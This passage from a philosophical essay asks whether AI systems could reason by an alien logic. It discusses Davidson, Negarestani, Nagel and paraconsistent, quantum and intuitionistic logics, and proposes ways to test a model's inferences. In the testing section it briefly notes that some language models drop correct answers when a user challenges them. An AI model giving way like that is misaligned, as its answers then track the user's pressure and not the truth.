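5. So anyone we succeed in interpreting will turn out to agree with us about a great deal, and we could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts or beliefs were radically different from ours.

The fourth step is the principle of charity, the rule that to interpret a speaker one must take most of their beliefs to be true and logically connected. Davidson says that charity is "forced on us" if we want to understand anyone. He gives the example of a ketch and a yawl, two-masted boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. A ketch sails past and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he is probably right about where the mast is and uses the word "yawl" differently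 from you.

Charity constrains how we translate words like "not" and "and" especially tightly. Suppose researchers are trying to interpret an unfamiliar machine in a harbour. It gives one signal when there is fog, and the same signal preceded by "zop" when there isn't. They find that "zop" works this way with rain, ice and ferries too, so they translate it as "not". If the machine occasionally gives both fog signals together on misty mornings, they can call it confused, or guess that this is how it reports mist. But if it starts giving both signals together about everything, in all weathers, they lose their evidence that it is contradicting itself, because they translated "zop" as "not" only when the machine used it to deny things, and it no longer does.

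Davidson considers whether we could identify a language without translating it, by showing that it organises the world or fits experience. He argues that only a collection of things can be organised. You can organise a closet by tidying the shoes and shirts in it, but you would be baffled if told to leave those alone and organise the closet itself. If the aliens' language organises things like stubbed toes and the sound of an oboe, it picks out the same things ours does, so it must be a lot like ours. He also argues that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory. An alien scheme that fits experience would then be one that is "largely true but not translatable".

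Davidson thinks we can't make sense of that either, for a reason he takes from the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski required a theory of truth for a language to imply, for every sentence in it, a statement like "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white." The German sentence is quoted on the left and translated on the right into the language we are using. Davidson concludes that we don't understand truth, as applied to language, independently of translation.

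Davidson thinks a chain of interpreters doesn't help much. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating anything. If he told us so, we would begin to wonder whether we had understood him. The same question could arise with AI if a model we understand reported on the thinking of a more alien model and added that most of it can't be put into English. I find Davidson's answer weak. If we had understood the Saturnian correctly about thousands of other things, and his reports about Pluto helped us predict what Plutonians did next, his word would be decent evidence that they were saying something.

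Davidson's conclusion is also narrower than many people who cite it suppose. He allows that a language may contain a predicate that no expression in another language matches, and says we can be clear about such breakdowns when they are "local enough", because we can compare them with the rest of the translation. He also refuses to conclude that all speakers share one conceptual scheme, since he thinks that if we can't make sense of saying that schemes are different, we can't make sense of saying that they are one.

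### Negarestani on the word "intelligence"

Negarestani's version is the one people most often use against Land's prediction of an intelligence beyond human concepts. He condensed his essay *The Labor of the Inhuman* into a few pages, and there, Negarestani, in *The Inhuman (shortened version)*, writes that "a conception of intelligence that has no intelligibility is only a dogma." (He adds that he now has critical objections to the piece, but doesn't say what they are.)

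One can reconstruct the argument like this. To call something intelligent is to say that it does well by some standard, for example that it solves a problem, notices a mistake or acts for a good reason. We have concepts for problems, mistakes and reasons. Someone who posits an intelligence beyond all concepts is saying that none of these concepts applies to it, which leaves them no basis for calling it intelligent.

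Negarestani defines the human by the ability to give, follow and revise reasons, and he thinks an animal or a machine could count as human in this sense. Triple Ampersand's review *Stupidity & Geist* (2019) says his 2018 book, *Intelligence and Spirit*, follows an imaginary artificial mind called Kanzi as it acquires language and self-awareness among adult guardians. He objects to confusing reasons with causes. Physical causes explain why a river cuts a canyon, but the river has no reasons for doing it. In an e-flux essay, he accuses believers in the technological singularity, a predicted moment when machine progress runs beyond human control, of this confusion. Faster chips and competing firms may cause something powerful to be built, but that doesn't by itself show that the result has reasons for anything.

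The argument is good against anyone who won't say what they mean by "intelligence". But it has a gap, because "intelligible" has to mean intelligible to someone. Negarestani says that intelligence grows along with the range of things it makes intelligible. A superintelligence that understood a great many things would satisfy this even if people understood none of them. To conclude that people must be able to understand the machine, he needs the further premise that whatever one reasoner can understand, the others can too. He may think this premise follows from the social character of reason, since he bases reasoning on language and shared practices, but people who compare us to dogs deny it.

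### The wood-sellers, and a thought we fail to think

In his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein describes people who stack timber in piles of varying heights and charge by the area of ground each pile covers. A visitor might try to correct them by spreading the logs from a tall, narrow pile over more ground and asking whether there was now more wood. They might answer that it was now a lot of wood and cost more. Wittgenstein says we would presumably conclude that they don't mean what we mean by "a lot of wood" and that they have a different system of payment.

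The wood-sellers seem to have an alien logic or arithmetic only until we fill in the story, which we can do in two ways. They may know that spreading the logs won't heat the house for longer, in which case they just have an odd way of charging, like a landlord who sets the rent by the number of windows. Or they may insist that spreading the logs makes more wood. Then we have to ask whether they run short of planks when they build a shed and fail to notice, and why every seller doesn't spread out his logs before the market opens. The more of these questions we answer, the more the wood-sellers look like people with a strange custom or a mistaken belief. If we refuse to answer them, we no longer know what we are supposed to be imagining.

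Conant thinks the logical alien in general is like this. To defend his claim about God and contradictions, Descartes distinguished touching a thought from embracing it, as one can touch a mountain without putting one's arms around it. Conant draws on Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* to suggest that there is no thought there to touch. When we talk about a thinker whose logic conflicts with ours, we have only the illusion of a thought, so there is no possibility for us to understand and then rule out.

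Conant (2025), in *Elucidation and Nonsense in Frege and Early Wittgenstein*, points out that Frege's formulation divides propositions into those that are legitimately constructed and those that are not, whereas the *Tractatus* holds that "every possible proposition is legitimately constructed." On the *Tractatus* view, nonsense consists of words to which nobody has given a meaning, rather than forbidden thoughts that lie beyond a boundary.

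If Conant is right, people who confidently deny that a machine could have an alien logic make no more of a claim than people who affirm it. Spinelli explains why in *Sofia Miguens (Ed.): The Logical Alien*, a review of a 2020 volume about Conant's paper. To affirm that logically alien thought is possible, to deny it, or even to ask about it, we would first need to grasp what it is, and on Conant's view we can't.

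Spinelli doesn't accept this, and his objection seems right to me. He uses Edmund Husserl's distinction between nonsense, such as "but or home", and absurdity, such as "round square". Nonsense has no meaning, but "round square" does, and we use that meaning when we judge that there are no round squares. Similarly, mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime number, work out what would follow, and conclude that there isn't one. They seem to reason well about something impossible. If that is correct, we can think about a logical alien and judge it impossible, but we then need an argument for that judgement, probably Frege's or Davidson's.

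An example in Conant's discussion of Hilary Putnam suggests that failing to make sense of something today doesn't show that nobody ever will. Putnam pointed to the claim that you can't return to where you started by travelling in a straight line in a constant direction. This had seemed as certain as anything could be, but modern cosmology gave people reason to abandon it. Putnam described the change as one in which "something literally inconceivable turned out to be true." He later argued that at least one principle was immune to revision, that not every statement is both true and false. Later still, he came to think that we can't make clear sense of asking whether such a principle could be revised. But people could explain the change in the straight-line case, like earlier changes in mathematics, so it doesn't support the idea of a logic that nobody could ever explain to us.

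### What we could recognise and what could exist

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel objected that Davidson's argument infers what could exist from what we could recognise or conceive. His example is people with a permanent mental age of nine, who can talk and know many things but can never understand Maxwell's equations of electricity and magnetism or Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof. If everyone were like that, Maxwell's equations would still be true, although no one could state them. A philosopher among them might argue that there can't be truths beyond what they could grasp, because none of them could make sense of such a truth. He would be wrong, and Nagel sees no reason to think that our own position is different.

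I think this succeeds as an objection to any argument that infers "there isn't one" directly from "we could never tell". But Nagel's people are poor examples of logical aliens. We can translate their language into part of ours, and when they reason that the shop is shut because it's Sunday, they reason as we do. Like the comparison with dogs, the example supports the possibility of alien concepts and of reasoning on a larger scale, but not of a different logic.

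Timothy Williamson made a similar objection by imagining Martians who tell us in fluent English that only the more childish parts of their own language have English equivalents. Cats can perhaps think simple thoughts but are physiologically incapable of thinking about complex numbers, and we might be incapable of thinking some Martian thoughts in the same way. Mantykoski (2006), in *Untranslatable Languages*, gives Davidson two possible answers. The first is that Martian is a language like ours, so people could in principle learn it even if most of its concepts are too hard for them in practice. He argues that intelligence comes in degrees but rationality doesn't, and that a research paper in quantum chromodynamics is still in English although most English speakers will never understand it. The second is that the Martians have a "superlanguage", which stands to language as language stands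 to what we share with our pets, but in that case it isn't a language and doesn't express truths.

Both answers concede more than Mantykoski intends. He allows that some people will never understand the physics, and that the reason might be biological, "a simple lack of processing power". If no teacher, notebook or amount of time could make up for that lack, the physics is beyond those people in principle, by the definition that matters for judging machines. So although he defends the claim that Martian is a language, he accepts that the Martians may have alien concepts in the strongest sense. His second answer defends Davidson by denying that the words "language" and "truth" apply to the superlanguage, but this leaves open what the Martians can do with it.

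A Davidsonian can also deny that the argument was about recognition. Pearson defends Davidson against Simon Blackburn's charge of verificationism, roughly that he reduces what is true to what we could check. On Pearson's reading, Davidson holds that a creature gets the idea of a mistaken belief, and so comes to have beliefs about the world at all, only by interpreting others who share that world. If so, a mind that could never take part in interpretation would have no beliefs for us to miss. This closes the gap Nagel points to, but it relies on Davidson's view that animals without language have no thoughts, which anyone who believes that a dog can work out which path its quarry took will reject. *Talking lions and lion talk* (1989) also suggests that charity is not enough here, since it defends Davidson by looking for a further principle underlying charity.

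Mantykoski's and Pearson's answers both assume that understanding someone means having a theory of their sentences. *On being "Other-minded"* (2003) disputes this, along with the widespread view in analytic philosophy that we can rule out logical aliens before meeting any. It traces that view to Davidson, argues that it is biased towards knowledge and objective description, and uses Wittgenstein's later philosophy to defend an account based on action and social context. For example, someone who had completely failed to translate what the wood-sellers said about quantity might still come to understand their trade by working in it for a year.

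This is a fair criticism of anyone who tries to interpret others without taking part in their activities. But the paper also rejects advance limits on what we can find intelligible, so it is hard to cite in support of the prediction that a superintelligence will be forever unintelligible. It removes a reason for saying that such a mind can't exist, and also a reason for saying that we couldn't get used to it. How reassuring this is depends on whether people and the machine would share enough activities for us to get used to it.

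### Is AI stranger than Davidson's speakers?

Davidson's interpreter starts with a person who holds sentences true in surroundings they can both see. Cappelen and Dever give reasons to think that AI systems are too strange for this starting point. They argue in their book that existing theories on which meaning depends on things outside the head, such as the causal history of a name, are anthropocentric because these theories rely on features of human speakers that a machine may lack.

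SmartCredit, the program that scored Lucie's mortgage application, for example, has had no contact with late payments or houses, and it is far from obvious that printing "550" counts as holding anything true. Cappelen and Dever tentatively suggest that the output is about risk because of the program's history. Its programmers trained it on millions of old cases, each with a score from a human credit assessor. After every attempt, the program adjusted its connections to bring its score closer to the assessor's. With other data, the same network might have ended up predicting people's favourite films.

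A defender of Davidson can answer that this history involves the assessors, whom anyone can interpret in the ordinary way, so SmartCredit's output gets its meaning from people. That seems a good answer for 550, but it doesn't help with 13,483, the number in the middle of the network that Lucie asked about, because no assessor ever gave a score for that. The same distinction applies to a language model. It writes English sentences about snow and train times, which we can interpret using the principle of charity, but its activations aren't sentences, and nobody knows in advance whether anything in them corresponds to holding a sentence true. If we can't interpret the activations by Davidson's method, the reason might be that they mean nothing or that the method was designed for speakers. I don't think we can tell which from his argument.

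*The philosophical disability of reason* objects to Negarestani's treatment of the mind as a set of functions that a machine could carry out, including forming concepts. It draws instead on the Soviet philosopher Evald Ilyenkov, who held that thought exists in social life before it exists in any one brain. Ilyenkov told the story of Alexander Suvorov, a deaf and blind man who took a doctorate in psychology. A student asked Suvorov how his mind could have developed when his senses were damaged. Suvorov asked why the student thought he couldn't see and hear, since he saw and heard with the eyes of all his friends and all humankind.

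If Ilyenkov is right, Negarestani is wrong about how to build a mind, but his complaint about Land gets stronger. On Ilyenkov's view, a machine that grew up outside every human practice would not be thinking at all, even in an unfamiliar way. Triple Ampersand's review of *Intelligence and Spirit* raises a more damaging difficulty. Though broadly admiring, it finds that the book leaves questions unresolved, including how normative judgements (judgements about what one ought to think or do) arise. Negarestani's argument depends on a distinction between having reasons and merely having causes. Until someone can explain how a physical system comes to have reasons, we can't say with confidence whether an opaque machine has them.

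### What the reply defeats and what it leaves standing

The reply works best against the claim that a machine reasons by laws that no person could set out and that conflict with ours throughout. Anyone who makes this claim needs evidence that the machine is drawing inferences, and they get it by using our logic to find premises, conclusions and denials in what the machine does. So as the evidence that the machine is reasoning gets stronger, the evidence that its laws are completely foreign gets weaker. Nagel can still insist that such a reasoner might exist unrecognised, and Davidson's more ambitious premises may not be strong enough to rule this out. But then nobody could be justified in saying that any particular system was such a reasoner. The reply works in the same way against the claim that a machine shares no concepts with us.

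This reply does not count against the milder version of the different-logic claim, on which a machine follows non-classical rules that people have already written down. Spinelli notes that classical and intuitionistic logicians disagree about excluded middle, yet neither side seriously supposes that the other isn't thinking logically. The arguments require only enough shared logic for interpretation to get started. They don't require agreement on every classical law, and they don't establish exactly which principles must be shared.

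The reply also leaves open the possibility of alien concepts, provided that they come a few at a time against a background we can translate, as Davidson himself says. He gives no reason to think that we could always learn the missing concept, so a machine might have some that people could not learn even in principle, and we could have fairly good evidence that it did. The reply does not count against unexpected results, reasoning on an enormous scale or unfamiliar methods.

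The remaining reading is that the machine isn't reasoning, which can be falsely reassuring. If we try for years to interpret a system and fail, and then follow Davidson and Negarestani in declining to call it a reasoner, we have only decided how to use a word. The system may still be a powerful optimiser, meaning a process that reliably pushes some part of the world towards outcomes that score highly on some measure. Natural selection has produced eyes, wings and camouflage without inferring anything. The procedure that trained SmartCredit found weights that no person could have written down, just by making small changes that lowered an error score. The arguments about charity and the meaning of "intelligence" concern when to attribute beliefs. They don't limit how much such a process can achieve, because a process doesn't need beliefs to have effects.

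One might object that a very powerful optimiser would have to reason, and I think this is probably right for many systems. To run an electricity grid through storms, strikes and fuel shortages it has never met before, a system would need to keep track of the storms and the fuel. Its behaviour would then vary with its surroundings, which would give an interpreter somewhere to start. The more varied the problems a machine solves, the odder it will be to insist that it has no beliefs. But natural selection has solved a huge variety of problems by trial and error over a very long time, and a fast enough machine might do something comparable in an afternoon. If that machine then cut off the power to a city, the harm would be the same even if philosophers had been right not to call it intelligent. Land's followers could therefore give up the word "intelligence" and keep most of what makes their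 prediction alarming.

People can understand a process even if it isn't reasoning. Biologists understand natural selection well, although it has no point of view for them to share. Whether people can understand a particular optimiser depends on how it works, so someone would have to examine it to find out.

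## Testing whether a system follows a different logic

Three non-classical logics that people have built show what a real departure from classical logic looks like and which inferences would reveal one in a machine.

### A logic that tolerates contradictions

Graham Priest published his Logic of Paradox, or LP, in 1979. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996, revised April 2026) sets out its rules. Every statement is true only, false only, or both true and false. "Not" swaps true only with false only and leaves "both" unchanged. True only ranks highest, then both, then false only. An "and" statement takes the lower value of its two parts, and an "or" statement takes the higher. A statement is acceptable if it is true only or both, and an inference is valid if its conclusion is acceptable whenever all its premises are.

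Let p be "it is raining", said in a mist so fine that we are willing to call the sentence both true and false. Let q be "the moon is made of cheese", which is only false.

| Statement | Value | Acceptable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | both | yes |
| not-p | both | yes |
| p and not-p | both | yes |
| p or q | both | yes |
| q | false only | no |

In the table, "p and not-p" is acceptable and q is not, so in LP a contradiction doesn't imply everything. The table also shows why the classical argument for the cheese moon, which infers q from "p or q" and "not-p", fails in LP. Both premises are acceptable but q isn't, because in LP "not-p" can hold without ruling out p. When "if p then q" just means "not-p or q", modus ponens fails in the same case, and some logicians add a stronger "if" to restore it.

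LP nevertheless agrees with classical logic about which formulas are always acceptable. One of them is the law of non-contradiction, "not both p and not-p". Even in the mist it has the value "both", which still counts as acceptable. So we could not learn whether a machine reasons classically or by LP by asking whether it accepts this law. We would have to see which inferences it makes.

People sometimes need paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. Niels Bohr's theory of the atom assumed that orbiting electrons give off no energy, but it also relied on Maxwell's equations, which imply that they do. Physicists used the theory without concluding that everything was true. Databases also pick up contradictions from typing errors and conflicting sources. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, 2025) describes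 a paraconsistent program that sends simple statements to a language model and gets back whether the model could verify each one and whether it could refute it. The program can keep reasoning even if the model does both. These uses don't require anyone to believe that contradictions are true, and most paraconsistent logics don't imply that they are.

### A logic from quantum mechanics

Measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives one of two results, up or down. Let p be "spin is up along x", q be "spin is up along z" and r be "spin is down along z", where x and z are perpendicular directions. Each statement means that measuring the spin along that direction would be certain to give the stated result.

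Quantum mechanics represents these statements as lines through the centre of a plane (strictly, a plane whose coordinates are complex numbers). The lines for q and r are at right angles, and p lies halfway between them:

spin-x up = (spin-z up + spin-z down) / √2

In quantum logic, "and" means the overlap of two regions, and "or" means the smallest point, line or plane that contains both. The lines q and r together fill out the whole plane, so "q or r" is true of every electron, and "p and (q or r)" is just p. But the line p meets q only at the centre, which doesn't represent any state, so "p and q" is never true. The same goes for "p and r". Therefore:

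- p and (q or r) = p
- (p and q) or (p and r) = never true

In classical logic, the distributive law makes "A and (B or C)" equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)". For example, if you have tea and either milk or lemon, then you have tea and milk, or tea and lemon.

The result is less mysterious given what "or" means in quantum logic. Bacciagaluppi (2013) explains in *Is logic empirical?* that each statement corresponds to a test, and that joining two statements with "or" gives the strictest test that an electron is sure to pass if it is sure to pass either of the original tests. An electron with spin up along x is sure to come out either up or down along z, but neither outcome is certain, since each has a probability of one half.

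In 1936 Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann suggested that quantum mechanics casts doubt on the distributive law. Hilary Putnam went further in 1968, writing that "we live in a world with a non-classical logic". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Logic and Probability Theory* describes a more modest reading, in which the statements are about measurement results. On this reading, the distributive law fails because nobody can make all the measurements at once, and nothing follows about logic itself. *Epistemic nature of quantum reasoning* (2015) objects that real measurements are imprecise, and that the law can hold again once the statements allow for this.

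Bacciagaluppi finds it fairly uncontroversial that quantum logic suits statements about quantum experiments. He thinks it is much harder to show that quantum logic is the true logic of everything, because its "or" would have to replace the ordinary one, not just be used alongside it. In his view, whether it does depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics. A case can be made under the many-worlds interpretation that the classical connectives (words like "and" and "or") emerge from the quantum ones, but not under two rival interpretations.

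### Intuitionistic logic and a translation

Intuitionistic logic, which drops the law of excluded middle, came out of a dispute about mathematical proof. In 1931, Andrei Kolmogorov suggested reading its statements as tasks. Asserting A then means claiming to have carried out a task, such as finding a number with a certain property, and asserting not-A means claiming to have shown that nobody can carry it out. For many open problems, mathematicians have done neither, so they can't always assert "A or not-A".

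Intuitionists and classical mathematicians can still follow each other, at least in arithmetic. Kurt Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen each found a way to translate classical arithmetic into its intuitionistic counterpart. The translation leaves "and", "not", "if" and "all" in place and makes two substitutions:

- "A or B" becomes "not (not-A and not-B)".
- "Some number is F" becomes "not every number is not-F".

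Classical arithmetic proves a sentence exactly when intuitionistic arithmetic proves its translation. For example, "A or not-A" translates to "not (not-A and not-not-A)". An intuitionist accepts the translation because it means only that not-A and its negation are not both true.

The translation loses some of the original meaning. When an intuitionist says that some number has a property, she means that there is a way to find such a number. The translated sentence means only that it would be contradictory for there to be none. But a classical mathematician can understand exactly what she is asking for and why his proof doesn't provide it. If a machine rejected "A or not-A", a tester should first check whether it was using "or" in the intuitionist's sense.

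### Has the logic changed, or only the words?

Quine thought that whenever people seem to disagree about basic logic, they are using logical words with different meanings. In *Philosophy of Logic* (1970), he imagined someone who accepts a sentence together with its negation. Quine argued that this person's word "not" no longer means negation, so he has changed the subject rather than denied the classical law against contradictions.

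This is a good warning for anyone testing a machine, but it doesn't show that logic can't change. Quine himself had written in 1951 that no statement is immune to revision, and mentioned giving up the law of excluded middle to simplify quantum mechanics. The two views are compatible if people can have good reasons to replace one "not" with another. They would then reason differently, though it would be misleading to say that they now deny what they used to believe.

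Bacciagaluppi's distinction between replacing a connective and adding one suggests a practical check. If a machine's word for "or" breaks the distributive law, but it has a second word that obeys all the classical rules for "or", then it probably has the ordinary "or" and an extra one for special purposes. If it has no such second word and can't be taught one, the difference is more than one of vocabulary. Quine's objection is harder to apply to some versions of quantum logic, because they keep the usual rules for "and" and "or" but only allow these words to join statements that someone could test together.

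### Carroll's tortoise and the adoption problem

In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a dialogue in which Achilles tries to get a tortoise to accept a conclusion about a triangle. The tortoise accepts the premises but not the conclusion. Achilles asks it to also accept that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise agrees, adds this to the list of premises, and still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles can go on adding premises forever, because the tortoise lacks the habit of going from premises to conclusions.

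Saul Kripke used a similar case against Quine in 1974. He imagined someone who believes that all ravens are black but can't infer that a particular raven, locked in a dark room, is black. Kripke tells him that every universal statement implies each of its instances. The man believes this too, but he can't apply it to the raven because it is itself a universal statement. Romina Padró named this the adoption problem. She claims that people can't adopt certain basic rules by accepting them as principles, because they can't use the principle unless they already reason by the rule, in which case they have no need to adopt it.

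Devitt and Roberts (2023), in *Changing Our Logic*, answer that people can train themselves to follow a new logical rule, just as a high jumper can start from written instructions for going over the bar backwards and practise until she no longer needs them. Padró doesn't count training as adoption, because she requires the reasoner to follow the rule only because they accept the principle. Devitt and Roberts reply that by this standard nobody could learn any skill from instructions.

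Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) limit the problem in another way. Applying a rule you have been told mainly requires modus ponens and the ability to fit particular cases into a general pattern, so someone who has both can adopt most other rules. They describe teaching an intuitionist to infer "A" from "not-not-A" by stating the rule, giving her an instance of it, and letting her draw the conclusion. They also point out that most proposed changes to logic drop or restrict a rule, which people can often do without first learning a new one.

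In *Kripke, Quine, the 'Adoption Problem' and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, Boghossian and Wright (2024) trace the original adoption problem to the assumption that following a rule means inferring what to do from a statement of it. They think one can reject this assumption, but they argue that a different adoption problem affects some basic rules.

None of this is a reason to think a machine couldn't have a different logic, because engineers build or train a machine's reasoning rather than getting the machine to accept principles. Devitt and Roberts note that a mechanical calculator follows rules for addition without containing any statement of them. A machine could end up with an unusual rule in the same way.

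The adoption problem matters more for testing. A machine that can state modus ponens, explain it and agree that it is valid may still fail to use it, like Lewis Carroll's tortoise. Testers therefore need to give it premises and see what it concludes.

### Choosing the inferences

The most useful inferences are ones on which the known logics disagree.

| Inference | Classical | LP | Intuitionistic | Quantum |
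| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and not-A; so B | valid | invalid | valid | valid |
| A or B; not-A; so B | valid | invalid | valid | invalid |
| Not-not-A; so A | valid | valid | invalid | valid |
| A and (B or C); so (A and B) or (A and C) | valid | valid | valid | invalid |
| If A then B; B; so A | invalid | invalid | invalid | invalid |

A machine that rejects the first two inferences and accepts the next two seems to be using LP. One that rejects only the third seems to be using intuitionistic logic. One that accepts the last isn't following any of these logics, because the three alternatives drop some of classical logic's inferences and add none.

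If a machine accepts the last inference, from a wet street to rain, it has usually made a mistake. We can test whether it is instead following an extra rule that lets it infer "A" from "if A, then B" and "B". Cohnitz and Nicolai mention that adding any further general rule to the classical rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if" makes everything provable. For example, "If the moon is made of cheese, then it is raining or it isn't" is true in classical logic because the second half is always true. "It is raining or it isn't" is also true, so by the extra rule, the moon is made of cheese. A machine that really followed the extra rule along with the classical ones would have to accept this and everything else. If it rejects this conclusion but still infers from a wet street that it has rained, it isn't following the rule in general and may just be inferring the most likely explanation.

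### Changing the content and the wording

A rule of logic depends on the form of an argument, so the tester should keep the form fixed and change everything else, most importantly whether the conclusion is believable. "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" is valid but has a false conclusion. "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" has a true conclusion but isn't valid. A machine that rejects the first argument and accepts the second is judging arguments by their conclusions rather than their form.

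Testing a system with invented words removes most of the influence of its beliefs. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) started with 40 syllogisms, arguments with two premises like those about penguins and roses, and made three more versions of each. One version replaced the meaningful terms with nonsense words. If a machine keeps to an unusual pattern when the argument is about blargs and zimons, its beliefs about the world probably don't explain the pattern.

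Testers can catch misunderstandings by rewording a question. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) used sentences like "adults have driving licences", which people accept even though some adults don't have one. People can reasonably infer by default that a particular adult has a licence, but this doesn't follow deductively. The researchers therefore asked models whether the conclusion "deductively follows", and asked again with "all adults" in the premise. A model that reads "adults" as "all adults" will seem to accept an invalid inference when it has only taken the sentence more strictly than the tester meant.

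Testers should also avoid naming the logic they are looking for. A language model's training text includes logic textbooks, so it might answer by the rules of LP just because someone asked it to. That wouldn't show that it normally reasons that way, just as a student can do an exercise on LP without changing how she reasons. Testers should also ask each question many times, because a language model's answers can vary.

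### Telling a different rule from a mistake

Suppose two programs track keys in an office. Each gets the premises "the key is in the drawer or on the hook" and "the key is not in the drawer", and each sometimes does not conclude that the key is on the hook.

The tester finds that the first program refuses only when its records contain both "the key is in the drawer" and "the key is not in the drawer". The program does the same with parcels and parking spaces, and in three languages. It is probably following a different rule, and a sensible one. If the records conflict about the drawer, an entry saying that the key isn't there is poor evidence that it is on the hook. LP permits the refusal. Adaptive logics, another paraconsistent family, describe the whole pattern, using the classical rule until a contradiction turns up.

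The second program refuses mostly when the hook is an unlikely place for that key. It accepts the same inference about blargs, and it changes its answer when the tester points this out, so the original answer looks like a mistake. Cohnitz and Nicolai define the logic someone reasons with as the rules they recognise as governing correct reasoning, which excludes inferences they would themselves call mistakes. Withdrawing an answer is therefore evidence about which rules the program recognises. But some language models also change correct answers when a user challenges them, so the tester should challenge correct answers too and compare how often the program changes them.

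Rules also depend on each other, which gives the tester another check. The classical argument for the cheese moon chains together two rules, "A; so A or B" and "A or B; not-A; so B". If a machine rejects the conclusion, it should also reject one of the two rules or refuse to chain them. If it accepts both rules and the chaining but still rejects the conclusion, it is probably responding to the conclusion's absurdity rather than following a different logic.

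The best test is to write down the rule that the machine seems to follow, use it to predict the machine's answers to several hundred new questions, and compare its accuracy with that of a rival explanation, such as "classical logic plus a preference for believable conclusions". If the unusual rule predicts better on subjects and wordings it wasn't based on, that is good evidence that the machine behaves as if it followed the rule. Devitt and Roberts distinguish this from the rule actually governing what happens inside the machine, which the tester can establish only by examining the computation.

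People can state any logic that a tester can identify this way, so it falls under the weaker version of the claim. The test can't show that a machine follows a logic nobody could state. If every proposed rule failed to predict the machine's answers, that result would fit such a logic, but it would fit random error and ordinary confusion just as well. As with Davidson's speakers, the tester would then have little reason to say that the machine was making inferences at all.

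### What language models do

People often judge arguments by whether they believe the conclusion. Psychologists have studied these "content effects" in syllogisms since at least the 1980s, and *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews earlier work that found them in language models too. In 2024, Lampinen and colleagues reported them for syllogisms and for a well-known puzzle about which cards to turn over to check an "if" rule. The same year, Bertolazzi and colleagues found that models choosing among several conclusions preferred plausible ones, whether or not they followed from the premises.

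More recent results show large differences between models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, from December 2025, tested 14 models on syllogisms where logic and common sense agreed and on others where they conflicted. Twelve did better when the two agreed, and the average difference was about 11 percentage points. The difference reached 46.9 points in the weakest models but was under 2 in the best.

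These results count against the idea that the models follow a different logic. A different logic should produce the same answers whatever the argument is about, but the subject affected these models' mistakes, in the same direction as people's. The best models were also the least affected by the subject. On these syllogisms, more capable models' answers fitted the classical standard better, whereas one might expect them to fit it worse if such models were moving away from human logic.

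Some evidence from inside the models supports this. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) cites 2025 work that found a three-stage mechanism for syllogisms in a language model and showed that parts of the model carrying information about beliefs could interfere with it. On this account, the model has a procedure for the inference, but beliefs sometimes disrupt it, roughly as we would describe a person making the same mistake.

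The models still do badly on some kinds of reasoning. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* also reports a 2025 result in which models scored between 23% and 70% on biomedical syllogisms without worked examples. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 28 models scored from 59% to 87% on reasonable default inferences, but only from 25% to 61% on recognising that the conclusions didn't follow deductively. The models therefore often treated a good guess as a proof, a mistake that is also common in people. On problems with contradictory information, models in the Claude family scored above 80%, while those in the older GPT-4 family ranged from below chance to 100%. A difference in skill or in reading the question is a simpler explanation for that range than a different logic in each version of GPT-4.

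Researchers now design tests that make content effects costly. The 2026 competition that FregeLogic entered used 960 syllogisms, balanced between valid and invalid arguments and between believable and unbelievable ones. It scored each system by

Score = Accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

where CE measures the content effect. A system that ignores content keeps its full accuracy as its score, and one that is accurate mainly when the conclusion is believable loses much of it.

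A high score on this test is good evidence that a system can apply classical rules to short arguments in ordinary language. A low score wouldn't show that it had a different logic, because the formula counts a consistent non-classical rule the same way as a careless mistake. Telling them apart would require looking at which arguments the system got wrong. Even then, most syllogisms wouldn't help, because they don't test how a system handles a contradiction, a double negation or the distributive law. Mathematical proofs test more of this. If a machine writes proofs that pass the proof-checking program Lean, whose standard axioms allow excluded middle, at least its finished proofs follow rules that people know.

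## Separating what cannot be followed in practice from what cannot be followed at all

Testers can find out which rules fit a machine's answers without following the computation that produced them. Whether anyone could follow that computation is a separate question, and for digital computers, part of the answer comes from mathematics developed in the 1930s.

### What a clerk with paper could do

In the 1930s "computer" was a job title. Thousands of people in business, government and research worked through calculations by rote, and Alan Turing invented his imaginary machines to describe what they did. Logicians call a procedure of this kind an effective method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), an effective method meets four conditions:

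- It consists of a finite number of exact instructions.
- Anyone who follows them without error gets the result in a finite number of steps.
- A human being can carry it out with only paper and pencil.
- It demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of instructions. The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and Alonzo Church put forward independently in 1936, is that Turing machines can carry out every effective method.

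According to the Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can calculate whatever a clerk can calculate by rote. To show that people could follow a computer, we need the converse, which is easier to establish. A Turing machine's program is a list of exact instructions, so a person can work through it. A digital computer does nothing that a Turing machine with enough tape couldn't do, so a clerk with unlimited paper and time could carry out every step of its work. If the program makes random choices, as language models usually do when they pick a token, the clerk can roll dice.

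The cost is enormous. A dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 140 billion operations for a single token. At one operation a second, without sleep:

140,000,000,000 seconds ÷ 31,600,000 seconds a year ≈ 4,400 years

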